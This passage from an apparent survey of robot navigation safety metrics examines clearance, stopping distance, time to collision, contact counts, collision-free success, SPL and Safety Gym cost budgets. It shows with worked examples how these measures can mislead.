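Extreme clips also don't show how often such situations occur. If someone runs HIGHLIGHTS for 5,000 simulations instead of 50, the five clips will probably look more dramatic even though the policy is the same. Amir and Amir recommend showing viewers how likely each state is. Bauer and colleagues point out that deliberate searches for failures also don't show how often those failures occur.

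Language models can also overreact to extreme runs. In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026), a language model that reviewed several conflicting runs to improve a policy focused too much on the worst ones. The remedy was to give it the median run, along with the number of successes and failures and the mean, minimum and maximum reward.

### What the caption should report

For the five worst runs in the room, a caption could read:

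> Of 100 runs, this figure shows the 5 with the smallest clearance. In all, 8 runs came within 10 cm of the table. Every run used the same policy (training seed 3) and the same layout. Dots mark the robot's position every 0.5 s. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s.

The selection rule and the number of runs let readers tell a typical path from an extreme one. The training seed identifies which trained policy produced the runs. A figure of random runs should also give the random number used to select them. If the layout varies, the caption should explain how the author generated the layouts and which one the figure shows. Readers need the speed because the line alone doesn't show whether the robot could have stopped in time.

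If the author picked a run by eye to illustrate the method, the caption should say so.

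## Measuring caution along a path

The caption for the five worst runs gave the smallest clearance and the robot's top speed. Both matter for caution, but they can favour different robots. Suppose a vase stands on the floor and two robots drive past it in straight lines. The slow robot passes 0.5 m away at 0.5 m/s. The fast robot leaves more room, 0.7 m, but drives at 1.5 m/s. Both can brake at 1 m/s². (To keep the sums simple, the second row treats the robots and the vase as points.)

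| | Slow robot | Fast robot |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest clearance | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |
| Time within 1 m of the vase | 3.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Time to collision on its present course | none | none |
| Speed divided by distance | 1.0 per second | 2.1 per second |
| Distance needed to stop | 0.125 m | 1.125 m |

The fast robot has the larger clearance and spends less time near the vase. But suppose each robot skids at its closest point, ends up heading straight for the vase and brakes as hard as it can. The slow robot stops 37.5 cm short, while the fast robot hits the vase at 0.92 m/s.

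### Clearance and time spent nearby

The smallest clearance in a run is $d_{\min}=\min_t d_t$, where $d_t$ is the clearance at time step $t$. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, compute it for simulated robots in kitchens, and set it to zero for any run with a collision. They measure from surface to surface, which matters when obstacles differ in size. If the centre of a robot 50 cm across passes 80 cm from the centre of an obstacle, the gap is 45 cm for an obstacle 20 cm across and 15 cm for one 80 cm across.

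The smallest clearance is measured at a single instant, so it doesn't show how fast the robot was moving or how long it stayed close to an obstacle. It also depends on the space available. In the middle of a corridor 1 m wide, a robot 50 cm wide has 25 cm on each side, however cautiously it drives.

Average clearance, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t d_t$, covers all $n$ steps of the run, but long safe stretches can hide a dangerous moment. A robot that spends nine seconds 2 m from the nearest obstacle and one second 5 cm from a vase averages 1.8 m, which is higher than the average for a robot that stays 1 m away throughout.

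Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026), in *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors*, report average clearance for a small drone and treat higher values as safer. In their most crowded simulation, two policies that reached the target without a collision in 62% of runs averaged 1.34 m. The best policy succeeded in 83% of runs and averaged 1.28 m. The 6 cm difference is small compared with the spread of about 26 cm, so we can't conclude that the best policy flew closer to obstacles. But average clearance clearly didn't reflect the large difference in success rate.

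The distance varied much more with the surroundings. For the best policy, it fell from 3.04 m with 8 obstacles to 1.28 m with 32. The formula measures the distance to each obstacle's position, which is apparently the centre of a cylinder with a 20 cm radius, so the real gaps were smaller than these figures.

The time spent within a set distance $r$ is the number of steps with $d_t\le r$, multiplied by the duration of a step. The fast robot does better on this measure simply because it is fast. The measure is most useful when something could go wrong at any moment, as when a sleeping dog might jump up, because the risk then grows with the time spent nearby. Its weakness is the sharp cutoff at $r$, since a robot that circles the vase for an hour at 1.01 m scores zero if $r$ is 1 m.

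### Speed, distance and braking

Bae and colleagues divide the robot's speed $v_t$ by its clearance $d_t$ at every step within 1.25 m of the obstacle, then take the mean and the maximum. They do the same for acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and combine all of these with the smallest clearance into an index. The maximum reflects a short burst of speed that the mean would smooth over, but it may also reflect a momentary artefact. If the robot detours widely enough to stay more than 1.25 m from the obstacle, the ratio is undefined and the run drops out of the comparison.

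The inverse of the ratio is the time the robot would take to reach the obstacle if it turned straight towards it. This time is 1 second for the slow robot and 0.47 seconds for the fast one.

The stopping distance also takes account of the brakes:

$$s = v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $a$ is the deceleration and $t_r$ is the delay before the robot starts to brake. The table is for $t_r = 0$, but learned policies can be slow to react. Bae and colleagues measured a median of 451 milliseconds between query and answer for one large model that controls a robot directly from camera images. A delay of 0.45 seconds would raise the stopping distance to 0.35 m for the slow robot and 1.8 m for the fast one.

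The ratio of speed to obstacle distance rises in proportion to speed, but braking distance rises with the square of speed. The ratio is 1 both for a robot driving at 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away and for one driving at 3 m/s from 3 m away. If both head straight for an obstacle and immediately brake at 1 m/s², the slower robot stops after 12.5 cm, while the faster one needs 4.5 m and crashes. The ratio is therefore fine for comparing runs of one robot at similar speeds, especially when nobody knows how well it brakes, but judging whether the robot could have stopped requires its stopping distance.

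Even so, a robot driving past a vase on a dry floor doesn't need 1.125 m of free space at its side. Stopping distance matters most when the obstacle could end up in front of the robot, because the robot might skid or a child might step out.

For encounters with people, Francis and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, list the minimum time to collision. At each moment, it assumes that the robot and the person will keep moving in a straight line. If $p$ is the person's position relative to the robot, $u$ their relative velocity and $R$ the sum of their radii, then

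$$\mathrm{TTC}=\min\{\,t\ge 0:\ \lVert p+u\,t\rVert\le R\,\}$$

and the run's score is the lowest value along the trajectory. A person who walks at 1 m/s towards a robot driving at 0.5 m/s, with a gap of 3 m between them, has a time to collision of 2 seconds. If their courses would miss by a centimetre, there is no time to collision at all, however fast they pass each other. The table says "none" for both robots for the same reason. Time to collision also ignores braking, so 2 seconds may be plenty for a slow robot and too little for a fast or heavy one.

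### States from which a collision is unavoidable

Suppose the fast robot is heading straight for a wide wall and starts to brake when it is 1 m away. It needs 1.125 m to stop, so it will hit the wall one second later at 0.5 m/s. The collision is already certain when the robot starts to brake. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, because every action available to the robot ends in a collision.

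Those actions include steering. If the obstacle is a narrow post, the robot may still avoid it by moving only 20 cm sideways. With a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the swerve takes 0.63 seconds, during which the robot travels about 95 cm forward. So from 1 m away at the same speed, the robot has just enough room to steer around the post, but it would still hit the wall.

Other machines can steer but not brake, so a stopping distance is meaningless for them. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar's drone flies forward at a constant 0.5 m/s and turns at up to 1 radian per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.5 m. If it flew straight at a wide wall, it would have to start turning while its centre was still at least 0.5 m plus half its own width from the wall.

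A path can therefore be unsafe before any contact. The time limit may end the run just before an unavoidable crash. More often, the robot passes through states where one plausible event, such as a child stepping out, would make a crash unavoidable. If the event doesn't happen, the run counts as clean. When a crash does happen, the first contact is also a poor guide to its cause. The robot in front of the wall should have braked more than a second before it touched anything.

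An evaluator can check a logged run by simulating several manoeuvres from each state, such as full braking and hard turns to either side, under stated assumptions about how the obstacles may move. If any manoeuvre avoids the obstacles, a collision was still avoidable from that state, at least in the simulation. If they all fail, a manoeuvre the evaluator didn't try might still have worked.

### How severe a contact was

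Once the robot has touched something, Bae and colleagues record the number of time steps in contact and the speed at the first of them. With $\alpha_t=1$ for a step in contact and 0 otherwise, these are

$$C=\sum_t\alpha_t,\qquad v_{t_c}\ \text{ with }\ t_c=\min\{t:\alpha_t=1\}$$

The number of contact steps can be a poor measure of how severe a collision is. In a simulation with 20 steps per second, a robot that scrapes along a cupboard for two seconds at 0.1 m/s has 40 contact steps. A robot that hits a child at 1.5 m/s and bounces off may have only one, although for the same mass it had 225 times the kinetic energy. The count also depends on the simulation's step length, and a benchmark that ends every run at the first contact can never count more than one per run.

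Speed at first contact is a better guide to the force of a blow, but it does not account for the robot's mass, the angle of impact, what the robot hit, or any harder collision later. The computed speed may also be lower than the speed of impact, because Bae and colleagues calculate it at each step from the robot's positions at that step and the next, and the obstacle may stop the robot in between.

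Penetration depth is the distance by which two bodies overlap, or how far the robot would have to move to get free. If $d_t$ is negative when they overlap, the deepest penetration in a run is $\max_t\max(0,-d_t)$. Real robots and furniture hardly overlap, so the measure is mainly useful for simulators and planned paths. In a simulator, it depends on how stiff the contact model is as well as how hard the robot hit. For a planned path on a map, it distinguishes a route that clips the corner of a sofa from one that goes straight through. *CoFL* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of distance to prepare training data for a system that plans paths across images of rooms. But its collision rate is the share of episodes with any collision, so both routes would count the same.

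### Four trajectories from NeuronsGym

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *NeuronsGym*, criticise collision counts for two reasons. A robot with a fixed chance of colliding will collide more often on a longer path. And when a robot slides along a wall, it is unclear how many collisions to count. They propose a measure called SFPL, for "safety weighted by path length", which is the share of the distance that the robot travels without contact. For one run it is

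$$\mathrm{SFPL}=\frac{\sum_t(1-\alpha_t)\,\delta_t}{p}$$

where $\delta_t$ is the distance moved in step $t$ and $p$ is the length of the path. They compared it with collision counts on four trajectories:

| Trajectory | SFPL (higher is safer) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.854 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.842 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.770 | 14 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 12 |

Li and colleagues then drew the four paths with contacts in red. On trajectory 1 the robot collided repeatedly in one place, which explains the high count, and on the others it slid along obstacles. They judged from the drawings that trajectory 1 was slightly safer than trajectory 2, and trajectory 2 safer than the other two. They concluded that SFPL is the more reasonable measure.

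Four hand-picked trajectories are enough to prove that the measures can disagree, and here they disagree on five of the six possible pairs. One of those pairs is trajectories 3 and 4, which Li and colleagues describe as consistent even though trajectory 4 has fewer collisions and a lower SFPL.

The cases can't show which measure is right, because the drawings are not an independent standard. A longer red line means a longer distance in contact, which is what SFPL measures, so anyone who judges safety by the amount of red will tend to agree with SFPL. Proper validation would require recording the contact forces or the damage in many randomly chosen runs and testing which measure predicts them better.

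SFPL also has weaknesses that these four cases don't show. A robot that drives 5 m without contact, rams a wall at full speed and keeps pushing for half a minute scores close to 1, because it covers almost no distance while in contact. Near misses don't affect the score. A robot can also raise its score by taking a detour. If it is in contact with an obstacle for 2 m of a 10 m path, it scores 0.8, but driving another 10 m without contact raises this to 0.9.

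### Personal space

A robot may make people uncomfortable even if it never touches them. Francis and colleagues therefore list social measures alongside traditional ones such as collisions and travel time. One social measure is personal space compliance, which is based on whether the robot stays at least 0.5 m from people.

Later work often divides the space around a person into zones and reports the share of time the robot spends in each. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) and *RESONATE* (2026) both use four zones, from intimate to public. *RESONATE*, which calls the choice of measures an open research problem, considers only the closest person, so a robot next to one person gets the same score as a robot in the middle of a tight group. *Metrics vs Surveys* also reports "social work", which adds up the forces that a model of crowd movement assigns to the robot and to every pedestrian within 5 m.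 This measure reflects the whole group, but how well it does so depends on the model.

*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) defines "social compliance" as the share of time spent inside a zone, so a higher number means more intrusion, despite the name. It averages this share over successful runs only. Its intimate zone ends at 0.25 m, so a robot that passes 0.4 m from someone would stay out of that zone but break the 0.5 m rule.

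The share of time spent intruding also depends on the length of the run. Three seconds of intrusion make up 30% of a 10-second run but only 10% of a 30-second run, so a robot can improve its score by moving slowly when it isn't intruding. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022) use the average duration of intrusion instead in *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms*, and note that the size of a comfortable personal space varies with place and culture.

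They also propose two measures of problems that distance alone would not show. One is the share of time during which the robot and a pedestrian are heading into overlapping areas, since this can force people to change course before the robot gets close. The other is the total time the robot and all the pedestrians need to reach their goals, which shows when a robot moves quickly because everyone else walks around it.

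Intrusion measures, however, don't show whether the robot or the person closed the gap. If a child walks up to a parked robot, the robot's score gets worse.

### Telling a wide detour from a careful pass

A robot can be cautious by going a long way around an obstacle or by slowing down beside it, and both may take about the same time. Suppose the direct route past the vase is 6 m long and takes 6 seconds at 1 m/s. One robot stays well away from the vase by driving 9 m at full speed, which takes 9 seconds. Another takes a 6.3 m path and slows to 0.3 m/s for the 1.2 m nearest the vase, which takes 9.1 seconds.

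Relative path length distinguishes the detour from the careful pass. It is the length of the robot's path divided by that of a reference path, so it is 1.5 for the detour and 1.05 for the careful pass. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) reports path length relative to the shortest path, along with the time spent in people's personal space. Bae and colleagues use the shortest collision-free path with the obstacle moved out of the way as their reference, so a ratio above 1 measures the detour around it. They leave path length out of their index because it mainly reflects the choice of route. A robot that takes the same long way around a cushion and a baby may be cautious, but its path length doesn't show whether it adapts to what it is passing.

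The ratio changes little when the path deviates slightly. On a straight 6 m route, moving 0.5 m to the side at the halfway point adds 1.4% to the length and moving 1 m adds 5%, although the difference in clearance could matter a lot. The ratio therefore has to be read together with clearance and speed near the obstacle.

The path-length ratio also depends on the reference path. The shortest collision-free path may graze every corner, so a robot that keeps a sensible distance from obstacles scores above 1 even if it makes no unnecessary detours. A fairer reference is the shortest path that keeps a required clearance throughout. If that path is 7 m long and the grazing one is 6 m, a robot that drives 7.2 m has a ratio of 1.03 instead of 1.2.

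With such a reference, a ratio below 1 means that the robot has either cut into the safety margin or stopped short of the goal. Liu and colleagues use a reference path that avoids passing close to obstacles where it can. In one part of their test on scans of real buildings, a general vision-language model that chose waypoints directly had an average ratio of 0.84 and collided in 90% of episodes. Their own system had nearly the same ratio, 0.85, but collided in 22%. Evaluators can therefore use relative path length to distinguish detours from careful passes only among runs that reach the goal without a collision.

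## Counting success and collision

To pick out the runs that reach the goal without a collision, an evaluator has to ask two things about every episode: whether the robot reached the goal, and whether it touched anything on the way. If a collision doesn't end the episode, there are four possible outcomes. Here they are for two fictional policies with 100 episodes each:

| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
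|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without contact | 78 | 45 |
| Reached the goal after contact | 2 | 35 |
| Ran out of time without contact | 18 | 5 |
| Ran out of time after contact | 2 | 15 |

Policies A and B both succeed in 80% of episodes and time out in 20%. But A collides in 4% of episodes and succeeds without a collision in 78%, while B collides in 50% and succeeds without a collision in 45%.

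The collision rate alone would not give a reader those last two numbers. If $S$ means reaching the goal and $C$ means colliding at least once, then

$$\max\big(0,\,P(S)-P(C)\big)\ \le\ P(S\text{ and not }C)\ \le\ \min\big(P(S),\,1-P(C)\big)$$

For B, this puts collision-free success between 30% and 50%, depending on how many of the collisions happened in failed episodes. Papers should therefore report collision-free success directly.

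When a collision ends the episode, every success is collision-free, but the success rate doesn't show how the other episodes failed. *ScanDreamer* (2026), which tests simulated drones, reports collisions and timeouts separately. One version of its system succeeded in 51.6% of episodes (with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points across training seeds), collided in 32.5% (8.8 points) and timed out in 14.4% (9.7 points). So policies with nearly the same success rate differed a lot in how often they crashed or ran out of time.

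A low collision rate can also be misleading, since a parked robot has a rate of zero. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested robots among 20 simulated pedestrians. Two rule-based methods, social force and ORCA, collided in 21% and 28% of episodes respectively. But social force ran out of time in 63% of episodes and reached the goal in 16%, while ORCA reached it in 68%. That is about 1.4 collisions per success for social force and 0.4 for ORCA.

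Readers also need to check what each rate counts:

- Bae and colleagues divide collision-free successes by all planned tasks, and a run that misses the goal never counts as collision-free, however clean its path. A's 18 clean timeouts would therefore lower its score.
- *TANGO* (2026) reports the share of episodes with a collision in one test and the average number of collisions per trial in another. Ten collisions in one of ten trials and one collision in each of the ten give the same average, but the share of trials with a collision is 10% in one case and 100% in the other.
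- *GaussFly* (2026) reports "oracle success" alongside ordinary success. It counts any run whose path enters the goal region, even if the robot carries on and crashes.

### Success through a pillar

The gap between success and collision-free success can be large. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move its tip to a goal past two upright pillars. The pillars aren't solid, so the tip can go through one and still reach the goal, with a small penalty for each step inside. The policy doesn't observe the pillars and can learn to avoid them only from the rewards and penalties in training.

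During training the pillars had a radius of 3 cm. Hao then made them wider and compared policies trained with and without an extra penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar. These are the collision-free success rates, averaged over 30 training seeds with 50 goals each:

| Pillar radius | With proximity penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 cm | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| 3.5 cm | 94.3% | 69.3% |
| 4.0 cm | 94.3% | 32.9% |
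| 4.5 cm | 94.3% | 22.8% |
| 5.0 cm | 93.5% | 17.2% |
| 5.5 cm | 89.4% | 9.5% |

The plain success rate does not show this decline. Hao notes that it stays near 100% even when a policy collides in 80% of episodes. With the widest pillars, the reported collision rates imply a plain success rate of about 99% without the proximity penalty and about 94% with it. Anyone choosing by plain success would therefore pick the policy without the penalty, which collides in nine episodes out of ten.

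The policies can't observe the pillars, so they follow the same paths in the lower rows despite the change in radius. With the proximity penalty, the smallest clearance averaged 4.8 cm around the original pillars, which left room for the pillars to grow by 2.5 cm. Without the penalty, it averaged only 1 cm.

If collisions had ended the test episodes, the same paths would have given a success rate of 9.5% instead of 99%. Readers therefore can't compare two papers' success rates without knowing what happens after a collision in each. Hao let episodes continue because, in preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy without the proximity penalty ended up colliding in every training episode.

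That choice meant collisions carried little penalty, and Hao acknowledges that the steep decline partly reflects this. But making the penalty 25 or 50 times larger helped only a little. Collision-free success was 8.8% and 18.0% for the widest pillars. The collision check also covers only the arm's tip, so it would miss the rest of the arm passing through a pillar.

### Contact in the successes of published agents

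Hao's pillars were built to be easy to pass through, but published navigation systems show a similar gap. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) introduced VLN-SAFE, a benchmark for agents that follow route instructions in everyday language, such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table". The agents can step forward, turn or stop in simulated copies of real buildings. An episode succeeds if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal, measured along a walkable route, and fails if the agent hasn't stopped after 500 actions. Pham and colleagues ran six published agents, without retraining them, on the same 1,839 episodes.

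The simulator, Habitat, doesn't compute physical impacts for the agent. It uses a navigation mesh, which is a map of the floor area where the agent's body fits. If a forward step would end outside the mesh, Habitat shortens it, and VLN-SAFE counts that as contact. With $p$ for the position before the step, $p^*$ for the position the agent was trying to reach and $p'$ for where it ends up, the simulator flags contact when

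$$\lVert p'-p\rVert^2+10^{-5}<\lVert p^*-p\rVert^2$$

The small constant keeps tiny differences from counting as contact.

A setting determines what the agent does next. With sliding, Habitat moves the agent to a nearby point on the mesh, so it glides along the wall. With blocking, Habitat rejects the step and the agent stays roughly where it was. For example, if an agent standing against a wall tries to take a 25 cm step into it at 30 degrees to the wall, the agent moves about 21.7 cm along the wall with sliding ($25\cos 30^\circ$) and stays in place with blocking. The simulator flags contact in both cases because the agent moved less than 25 cm.

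The results for the six agents are below, as percentages. Collision-free success is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes without contact.

| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Collision-free success, sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 31.4 | 56.8 | 29.2 |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 41.7 | 37.7 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 34.0 |
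| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 34.4 |
| CMA | 30.2 | 12.1 | 40.9 | 17.8 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 10.4 | 41.5 | 12.9 |

With sliding, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successes included contact. OmniNav ranked first on success but fourth on collision-free success. The median first contact came 32% to 46% of the way through the episode, so contacts weren't limited to the area near the goal. On a set of longer routes, where Pham and colleagues tested only ETPNav and ETP-R1, almost four in five successes included contact.

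A total count of collisions would not have shown this, because most steps with contact occurred in failed episodes. Successful episodes contained only 1.2% to 42.1% of them, depending on the agent.

Blocking cut success by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Among episodes that succeeded with contact under sliding, 44% to 91% failed under blocking, because the agent got stuck where it would otherwise have slid past. Between 11% and 42% of the collision-free successes also failed under blocking. Some of those failures are probably due to chance, since a run without contact should go the same way under both settings.

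Despite this large effect, only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed state which setting they used. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) found that learned agents exploited sliding in ways that don't carry over to real robots, and added an option to Habitat to turn sliding off. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) describes blocking as common practice for agents that have to find the place shown in a photograph. But it also checked the public code of several such systems and found that one, FGPrompt, still used the default, which is sliding. Comparing FGPrompt's success rate with the others' therefore partly compares simulator settings.

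The method of detecting contact matters just as much. Some programs don't have access to the simulator's flag, so they infer contact when an agent tries to step forward and hardly moves. Pham and colleagues reproduced this test with a threshold of 0.1 mm, under which the agent that slid 21.7 cm along the wall would count as having no contact. With sliding, the test missed between 77.7% (ETP-R1) and 87.6% (OmniNav) of the episodes with contact. It found contact in 6.4% of ETP-R1's successes, compared with 41.7% using the flag. The test is still a reasonable way to tell whether an agent is stuck.

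The flag doesn't record the force or speed of a contact, or what the agent touched. It also can't detect contact with moving people or with objects missing from the mesh, so 37.7% is the share of runs that reached the goal without hitting the edge of a map.

### What a collision guard changed

Pham and colleagues then built a guard that checks each forward step before the agent takes it. The guard rejects a step if the agent has already tried to move forward from almost the same position and heading and moved less than 1 cm, or if the depth cameras show that the step would end within 5 cm of an obstacle. After rejecting a step, the guard looks for the smallest turn that leads to a clear path, takes one step that way and returns control to the agent. After repeated rejections based on depth, it lets some doubtful steps through so that the agent doesn't get trapped.

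With blocking, the guard removed 62% to 98% of contact steps across five agents. It raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points and collision-free success by 3.4 to 10.8 points. With sliding, success hardly changed for the four agents tested, but collision-free success rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points, so measuring success alone would have missed the guard's benefit.

Testing the two checks separately on ETP-R1 with blocking showed that they do different jobs:

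| Version | Success | Collision-free success |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50.5% | 29.1% |
| Memory of blocked steps only | 57.6% | 29.1% |
| Depth check only | 52.9% | 39.2% |
| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% |
| Perfect knowledge of the mesh | 62.6% | 61.3% |

The memory frees a stuck agent, but only after it has touched something, so it can't make a run collision-free. The depth check can prevent the first contact. The last row uses the same escape moves with a perfect map, which suggests that most of the remaining contact comes from boundaries the depth check missed.

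Whether the guard appears to reduce collisions also depends on how they are counted. For CMA with blocking, contact steps fell from about 300 per episode to 6, but the number of separate contacts rose from 3.6 to 5.8, because the agent kept moving and briefly touched more things instead of pressing against one wall for hundreds of steps. Pham and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers. They have not tested the guard on a physical robot.

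### Averages that leave out the hard cases

With blocking, StreamVLN's collision-free success rate fell from 34.4% to 22.8%. The share of its successes that included contact also fell, from 38.5% to 17.6%. This lower share was not an improvement, because many of the runs that hit something now failed and no longer counted among the successes.

Any average over only some of the runs can mislead in this way. Suppose two robots each drive through 80 easy layouts and 20 hard ones. The careful robot reaches the goal every time, in 20 seconds on easy layouts and 60 seconds on hard ones. The reckless robot takes 22 seconds on easy layouts and crashes on all the hard ones. Their average times over successful runs are

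$$\frac{80\times 20+20\times 60}{100}=28\text{ s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{80\times 22}{80}=22\text{ s}$$

The reckless robot looks 6 seconds faster, although it is slower on every layout that both robots complete.

Both *GaussFly* and Yao and colleagues average the time to the goal over successful episodes only, which can make a method that usually fails look fast. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, where pedestrians walked in tight groups, social force had the shortest average time of nine methods, at 9.4 seconds. The next shortest was 14.9 seconds. But social force reached the goal in only 2.56% of 1,250 episodes and collided in all the others, so its average comes from 32 runs.

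Including failed episodes doesn't necessarily help. Yao and colleagues average path length over all episodes, and social force had the shortest paths there too, at 9.9 m, presumably because a crash cuts the path short.

One solution is to compare times only on layouts that both robots complete, which gives 20 and 22 seconds in the example, and to report failures separately. Another is to count each failure as the full time limit, as *OSCAR* (2026) does. With a limit of 120 seconds, the reckless robot's average becomes 41.6 seconds, but this result depends on the limit. *OSCAR*'s limit of 3,600 seconds would raise the average to 738 seconds, which would show little except that the robot often failed. *OSCAR* attributes the poor average of one of its baselines to the large time limit.

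Clearance has the same problem when researchers average it only over runs without a collision. Liu and colleagues did this when they tested their system on a real robot, with five trials in each of four situations:

| Situation | Trials with a collision | Average smallest clearance, collision-free trials | Same average, counting collisions as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static layout A | 1 of 5 | 4 cm | 3.2 cm |
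| Static layout B | 0 of 5 | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Static layout C | 1 of 5 | 5 cm | 4 cm |
| Moving obstacle that reacts to the robot | 4 of 5 | 11 cm | 2.2 cm |

The robot reached its target in all 20 trials. The moving obstacle caused by far the most collisions. It also had the largest reported clearance, 11 cm, but that figure comes from its only trial without a collision. In the last column, which is calculated from the published figures, each trial with a collision counts as zero clearance, and the moving obstacle ranks last.

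Averaging over a subset of runs can also make a safer robot look worse. Speed at first contact is defined only for runs with contact. If a robot grazes something at 0.1 m/s in nine runs and crashes at 1 m/s in the tenth run, the average is 0.19 m/s. Eliminating all nine grazes raises the average to 1 m/s. Papers should therefore report the number of runs included in such an average.

### Single scores for safety and speed

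Many navigation papers combine success and efficiency in one number called SPL, for success weighted by path length:

$$\mathrm{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(d_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the length of the robot's path, and $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path. Failed episodes score zero regardless of path length. *ADAPT* (2026) also reports a version that uses the number of actions instead of distance.

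SPL avoids the bias from averaging over successes only, but it has no term for collisions. Unless a collision counts as a failure, a robot that scrapes along the wall on the shortest route scores 1, while one that takes a 20% longer route to stay clear of the wall scores 0.83. Hao's policies had average path lengths of 0.48 m without the proximity penalty and 0.57 m with it. Taking 0.48 m as the shortest path, their SPL with the widest pillars would be roughly 0.99 without the penalty and 0.79 with it, even though the policy without the penalty collides in 90% of episodes.

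With sliding, the collision guard lowered ETP-R1's SPL slightly, from 0.555 to 0.552, while collision-free success rose from 37.7% to 50.1%.

An evaluator can fix the most obvious problem by setting $S_i$ to 1 only for collision-free successes. But a robot could then score 0.7 either by always arriving safely on a route 43% longer than necessary or by taking the shortest route and crashing in 30% of episodes. The score used with the BARN test courses is ambiguous in the same way because it combines success with travel time.

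Combining time and collisions into one score requires choosing how many seconds to add for each collision, and that choice can decide which robot wins. Suppose one robot averages 20 seconds and collides in 10% of runs, while another averages 26 seconds and collides in 1%. The faster robot wins only if each collision adds less than about 67 seconds. The right penalty can't be determined from the test data, but if times and collision rates are in separate columns, readers can apply the penalty that suits their own robot and surroundings.

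## Cumulative cost, budgets and the worst episodes

Results tables in safe reinforcement learning already show performance and harm in separate columns, typically as the average return and the average cost per episode. The benchmark determines which events add to the cost, and many published numbers come from one family of benchmarks.

### Hazards, robots and a budget of 25

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while learning. Each environment is a simulated floor with one of three robots. Point can turn and drive forwards or backwards, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. The robot has to move to a marked circle (Goal), press a highlighted button (Button) or push a box into a circle (Push). A new target appears after each success, so the return depends on how many targets the robot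 reaches in an episode.

The robot also has to avoid some of the things around it. Hazards are flat circles that it can drive across, vases are fragile, pillars are fixed, and "gremlins" move. Level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. PointGoal1, for example, is the Point robot doing the Goal task at level 1. By default, the cost is 1 for every time step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. PointGoal1 contains a vase, but hitting it adds no cost.

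Ray and colleagues left the budget to the user. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark, and its usual budget is 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps, so a robot can spend 2.5% of a full-length episode in hazards. One slow drive across a single hazard can use up the whole budget, so a budget of 25 does not mean 25 collisions. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues capped the cost at 1 per step, whereas Tetteh and Fleming describe the Safety-Gymnasium cost as a sum over the kinds of violation, so touching a vase while inside a hazard can add 2.

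A flat charge per step treats grazing the edge of a hazard like driving through its centre. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark modelled on Safety-Gymnasium, instead use a graded cost for round hazards. If the robot is at distance $x$ from the centre of a hazard with radius $r$, it pays

$$c_t = k\,\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{x}{r}\right)$$

where $k$ is a fixed weight. With $k=1$ and a radius of 50 cm, a robot 45 cm from the centre pays 0.1 per step and a robot at the centre pays 1. Driving straight across the middle at constant speed costs half as much as it would with a flat charge, so a budget of 25 covers about 50 such steps instead of 25. Grading doesn't remove every ambiguity, since ten steps near the edge still cost as much as one at the centre. Tomilin and colleagues also made the navigation tasks harder, and they warn that scores are not comparable with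 those from Safety-Gymnasium.

Many of the algorithms tested on these benchmarks are Lagrangian methods, which subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and raise that multiple while the average cost is over budget. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead calculates a new penalty at every update. In Ray and colleagues' first results, averaged over 18 environments, two Lagrangian methods reduced the cost above the budget to about 2% or 3% of the level for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, but they earned only 24% and 33% of PPO's return. CPO earned 78% of PPO's return, with 59% of its excess cost.

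### Violations during training

A policy that is safe after training may have broken thousands of vases during training. This harms nobody in a simulator, but with a physical robot the violations happen in the real world. Ray and colleagues therefore also report the cost rate, the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes, a cost rate of at most 0.025 keeps the average cost per training episode within a budget of 25.

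Suppose one training run costs 25 per episode throughout, while another costs 50 per episode for the first half and nothing afterwards. Both have a cost rate of 0.025. Tomilin and colleagues use a measure that distinguishes them because it counts only the excess over the budget $d$:

$$\mathrm{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

Here $C(t)$ is the policy's average episode cost after $t$ training steps, and training starts at step $T_0$ and ends at step $T_1$. The first run scores 0 and the second scores 0.5.

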